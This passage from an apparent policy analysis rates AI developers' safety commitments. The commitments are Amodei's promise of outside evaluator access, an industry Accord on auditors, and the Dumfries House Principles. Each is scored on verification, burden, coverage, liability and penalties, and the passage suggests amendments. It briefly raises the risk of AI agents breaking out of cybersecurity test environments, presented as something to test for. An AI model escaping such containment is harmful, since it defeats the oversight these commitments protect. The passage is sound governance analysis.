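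Amodei's promise best meets these conditions. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic has a team of evaluators with employee-like access, though they may disagree about what counts as "employee-like". The promise also required something new of the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR had already examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but that was a single exercise, whereas Amodei promised continuing access. The promise meets the coverage condition because an evaluator who finds a gap in Anthropic's monitoring makes an accident there less likely, whatever its rivals do. It would fail this condition as a first step towards an industry-wide slowdown. It does not shift liability, since Anthropic asked for nothing in return and a critical report would help a victim in court.

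The two partial marks come from what Amodei left out. He wrote that evaluators would verify the company's practices and report incidents, but did not say they could publish. The October terms mostly fixed this, except for the redactions. He could meet the condition fully by adding that someone outside Anthropic, such as a government official with a security clearance, must approve each redaction. On consequences, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a secret breach as deception, but Anthropic is free to end the arrangement openly. He could make leaving expensive by adding a sentence that promises six months' notice and no new frontier training during that time.

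The Accord's signers named actions that outsiders can check, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. Whether those actions go beyond what a company would have done anyway depends on the company. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but more than two weeks before the signing, Altman had already promised evaluators. The Accord would more clearly require something extra if each auditor had to judge whether the controls are strict enough and each company had to fix serious faults before release, because few developers would do that unprompted.

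The Accord only partly meets the verification condition because an auditor checks the controls but need not tell the public anything. Requiring the findings to be published within 30 days would fully meet it. The Accord also sets no penalty for a breach. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force, which could create a penalty. So could a clause in which each signer agreed to stop training its largest models if it missed a deadline, until it caught up.

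Like Amodei's promise, the Accord meets the coverage condition for accidents involving a signer's own models. It only partly meets the liability condition, because a clean audit may help a signer in court more than it protects the public. The signers could fix this by promising not to cite compliance with the Accord as a defence when an injured person sues.

The Dumfries House Principles meet only the liability condition, because promises this general give a signer no defence in court. The signers named no specific act, so outsiders can't measure the burden on them, verify compliance, or tell whether the principles would work without the developers who stayed away. The companies could change several of these assessments by promising that no agent will start a cybersecurity test until a separate team has tried and failed to break out of the test environment, and that an outside evaluator will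 publish whether they did this. The Ditchley Foundation, which drafted the principles, could announce the removal of any company that skipped the step. Some companies would probably refuse to sign that version, but the precaution would still protect outsiders from the agents of those that signed.
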